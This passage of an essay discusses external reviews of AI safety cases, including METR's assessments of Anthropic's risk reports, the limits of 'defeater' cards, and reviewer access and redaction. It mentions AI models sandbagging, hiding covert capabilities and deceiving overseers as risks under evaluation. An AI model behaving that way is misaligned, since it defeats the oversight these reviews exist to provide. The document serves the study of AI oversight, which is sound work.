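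There is little evidence that the cards help. Their inventors filled them in for two systems, a drone that must avoid other aircraft and a program built from DNA molecules, and published twelve more cards from seven safety-critical systems. They have not yet studied how other people use the cards. In their main example, the drone card and the accompanying text give the doubted claim different numbers, a mistake of the kind the form should prevent. The inventors also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer fills the list with trivial doubts and leaves out the serious ones. A card for a trivial doubt, such as a typing error in a stored flag, would look as thorough as one for a serious doubt, such as sandbagging.

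### A reviewer that agreed with the developer

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a more favourable conclusion about Anthropic in October 2026. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered Anthropic's argument that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment as of July. That section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight claims. The first, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, is close to DeepMind's claim about stealth. Anthropic lists the possibility that the first claim is wrong among the report's limitations.

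Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, not the quality of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR relied mainly on inability, while Barrett and colleagues wanted to remove it from their case. The two positions are compatible because whether a model probably lacks an ability is a different question from whether the developer has proved it. Someone who is 85% sure that a model lacks an ability can sensibly guess that it does lack it, and may be right, but still not accept the developer's argument as the proof that Assurance 2.0 requires.

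METR's conclusion does not apply to hacking, because a model can be poor at deceiving its overseers and excellent at breaking into computers. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability. The distinction between a best guess and an adequate argument is still relevant. For example, OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol is below Critical could well be correct even though its account of the main test omits the number of runs.

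An agreement that depends on limited capabilities can also become outdated quickly. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found the risk of catastrophe low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for that ability.

### Access and independence

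For its light October review, METR read only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The team that reviewed DeepMind's case worked from published papers, so it could not have found omitted examples like these.

By providing access, Anthropic gained some power over the result. It could have vetoed the October review or removed parts of it, but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. In September, METR (2026) had assessed another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

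Closer contact also allows more than one round of review. METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report that Anthropic dated 11 February, and by 3 March Anthropic had sent METR a revised version to review. The April reviewers of DeepMind's case published a single round after three months, and a cyber claim can be nearly out of date by then.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the deepest access, but it is also the report that outsiders can check least. Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that the redactions mattered. Reviewers of a cyber case would have another reason for secrecy, because details of a working exploit can help attackers. They could still publish how many targets the model attacked,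 how many attempts it had and how much each attempt cost, which would let readers calculate an upper bound without learning how to carry out an attack.
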